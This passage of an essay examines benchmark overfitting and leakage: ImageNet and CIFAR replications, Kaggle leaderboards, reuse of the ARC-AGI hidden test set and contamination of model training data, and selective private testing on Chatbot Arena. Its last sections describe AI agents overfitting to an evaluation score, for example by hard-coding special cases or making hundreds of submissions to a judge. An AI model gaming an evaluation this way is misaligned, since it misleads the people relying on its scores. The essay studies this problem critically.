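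Every model did worse on the new images. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, cudaconvnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

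A fall of 11 points looks like overfitting, but three different things can cause it. Recht and colleagues write the fall as a sum:

original score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which reuse has inflated the original score. The distribution gap is the difference in difficulty between the original and new images, and sampling error is the effect of chance in which new images the researchers drew. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about a point. The other two gaps are both unknown, so we can't tell from a single model's drop in score how much of it came from overfitting.

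Comparing many models helps to separate the two. Later models lost fewer points on the new images than earlier ones did. If tuning had inflated the scores, they should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning on the same images. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points on the original ImageNet images to 28.2 on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 the best model's lead over cudaconvnet grew from 9.9 points to 18.0. The gains people had made by tuning on the old images carried over to new ones.

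Recht and colleagues therefore blame the distribution gap, and showed how large it can be. They asked crowd workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, then built three new ImageNet test sets that differed in how often workers had picked their images. All the images had correct labels. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that best matched the original and by 3.2 points on an easier set, but rose by 2.1 points on the easiest.

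The argument has three weaknesses. Recht and colleagues concede that test-set reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the rankings and the leads intact. The set on which scores fell 11.8 points also matched the original on the workers' choices, so if difficulty explains the fall, those choices did not capture that kind of difficulty. And a harder test can widen the gap between strong and weak models, which could hide a little overfitting among the later models. The results do rule out the more serious possibility that years of apparent progress exist only on the old test images.

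### Why people overfit so little

These records show far less overfitting than worst-case theory allows. One explanation is that competing models resemble one another. If two models fail on mostly the same items, luck shifts both scores together, so picking the higher score causes little overfitting. Recht and colleagues found that the image classifiers in their study shared many errors on CIFAR-10. Kaggle entrants used a much wider range of methods and still overfitted very little, which counts against this explanation. However, Roelofs and colleagues suspect that many entrants relied on the same few software libraries.

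Another explanation is that ordinary methods can produce only a limited range of models. A researcher who trains a standard network on a fixed training set, and discards it if it fits that set badly, has few ways to encode the quirks of the test items. Bertran and colleagues make a related argument about strategies, and support it by compressing successful ones into 32 tokens. Both arguments assume that people and agents use ordinary methods. An agent that writes special cases into its code can choose from far more programs, and Bertran and colleagues' agents did overfit when given the validation data.

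Blum and Hardt suggested that the research community also follows something like their Ladder without meaning to, since people mostly build on results that beat the record and forget the rest. That limits how much one group learns from another, but each group still sees all of its own scores and can learn from its failed attempts. Recht and colleagues say their results give little reason to prefer either the Ladder explanation or the explanation based on the limited range of models.

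Incentives probably matter on Kaggle, where the prize depends on the private score and an entrant who chases the public score risks losing it. But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because researchers who published ImageNet results had no private leaderboard, and their reputations depended on the visible score.

### Ten thousand scores from a hundred puzzles

Contest organisers seldom say how many scores on a hidden test set they have revealed, but the organisers of the ARC-AGI contests have published an estimate. ARC-AGI is a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one coloured grid being transformed into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

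Four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles to give entrants scores while they were still working. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores this way. They write that a single score reveals little, but that over thousands of attempts entrants could compare changes in their scores with changes in their programs and infer what the hidden puzzles were like. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the contests, also acknowledged "some risk of overfitting" after the 2024 contest.

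They describe a risk rather than a measured effect, but their figures allow a rough check. The program that won in 2024 scored 53.5% on the private puzzles and 56.0% on another 100 puzzles, which the foundation had introduced that year mainly to test commercial models. A program that had badly overfitted to the private puzzles should have done worse on the others. With 100 puzzles, each score has a standard error of about five points, so this check could miss moderate overfitting, and the two sets may not be equally hard. The answers themselves were unlikely to leak through the scores, because each answer is a grid of up to 900 cells in ten colours, which has too many possibilities to guess. Entrants were more likely to learn which kinds of rule the puzzles used.

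The same program scored only 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the new version the foundation released in 2025. As with ImageNet, the fall doesn't prove overfitting, since the designers deliberately made the new puzzles harder. Leakage was one of five weaknesses they wanted to fix.

The foundation also changed how it reports scores. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" puzzles for scores during the contest and 120 private ones for the final result, essentially the same design as Kaggle's. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in the first contest under the new rules, more than the estimated total for the previous four. The designers also balanced the sets so that average human accuracy differs by at most one point between them, which makes a gap between a program's scores easier to interpret. On the older version, the public evaluation puzzles were generally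 easier than the private ones, which may explain part of the 10–20% drop from public to private results in the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Only 13 of the 66 papers surveyed reported both results.

By early 2026 the organisers had found a problem that withholding scores could not fix. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle as bare numbers, its reasoning included the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data included a lot of ARC data. They argue that a model can overfit in this way whenever the public and private puzzles are too similar, even if nothing about the private ones has leaked. Any improvement would have come from overfitting to the audit's distribution, but they could not measure how much the ARC data helped,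 and the colour scheme alone does not reveal a puzzle's rules.

ARC Prize responded mainly by changing the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive environments that an agent has to explore. ARC Prize now also relies on AI companies' agreements not to keep the semi-private puzzles, plans a new version roughly every year, and monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. A narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private puzzles have leaked, but the gap also narrows when models approach full marks on both sets.

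### Testing many models and publishing one

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. The site has no fixed set of questions for a company to memorise, but a company can test several unreleased models and publish only the best.

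Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies did this on a large scale. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

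Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck alone could improve a score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company exploits that noise when it picks the highest of many scores. With margins of about 21 points on each score, the luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, probably lower because of the larger number of votes. Both figures are well below the largest in *The Leaderboard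 Illusion*, which gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 models in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Those numbers came from a simulation, and LMArena objects that its spread of scores was arbitrary.

The operators also argue that the advantage disappears as new visitors vote on the published model. New votes remove the part that came from luck, but a company that tests 27 models can also find the one that best suits the Arena's visitors, who may prefer a certain style of answer, and that part of the advantage remains. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Whether it is a benefit depends on how well visitors' votes predict what other users need.

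Singh and colleagues offer some evidence that they can diverge. They trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from the Arena. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators reply that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. Training on the Arena's data is also a much stronger form of disclosure than seeing a score.

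Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that the operators' first replies ignored the main issue, that companies could test dozens of models and quietly withdraw the ones they did not choose. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private models, for example to three at a time. Under the policy that LMArena updated in May 2025, companies may still test several unreleased models and privately receive their scores and up to 20% of the votes. If a company tests more than 10 at once, the published score is labelled "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes. This addresses scores that were high by luck, but companies can still choose which of their private models to release.

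### From contestants to agents

Comparing Kaggle's public and private leaderboards measures how much entrants overfitted to the public test items. But every entrant had seen public scores. Without a randomly assigned group that hadn't, the comparison can't show whether the scores helped entrants find better models or drew their effort towards the wrong ones. The public and private items also usually come from the same source, so the comparison misses any overfitting to the kind of data that the contest used.

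Comparing frequent and occasional submitters would not solve this, because entrants choose how often to submit. Someone who submits every day may be more skilled, have more free time or be stuck. If frequent submitters had larger gaps between their public and private scores, seeing the public scores more often might have caused the gaps, or people with weak methods might have needed more attempts.

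People also make far fewer submissions than agents can. The 2025 ARC contest had about ten entries per team, and the Kaggle photo contest that Blum and Hardt studied had about nine. Karpathy's loop runs roughly a hundred experiments in a night, and one agent made over 400 submissions to a single judge during the development of *EdgeBench*. A contest's total number of entries is a poor guide to how much an agent might overfit, because rival teams don't pool everything they learn, whereas a single agent can plan each submission using all its earlier scores.

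One team worked somewhat like an agent in a 2014 Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, which attracted nearly 2,000 participants. The team, led by the physicist Luboš Motl, said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), a plot of the team's results has a sharp peak on the public data and none on the private data. The team was first on the public leaderboard and finished eighth. The top ten had similar scores, so the fall of seven places may represent only a small loss in performance, but the peak is what one would expect from an agent pursuing an audit score.
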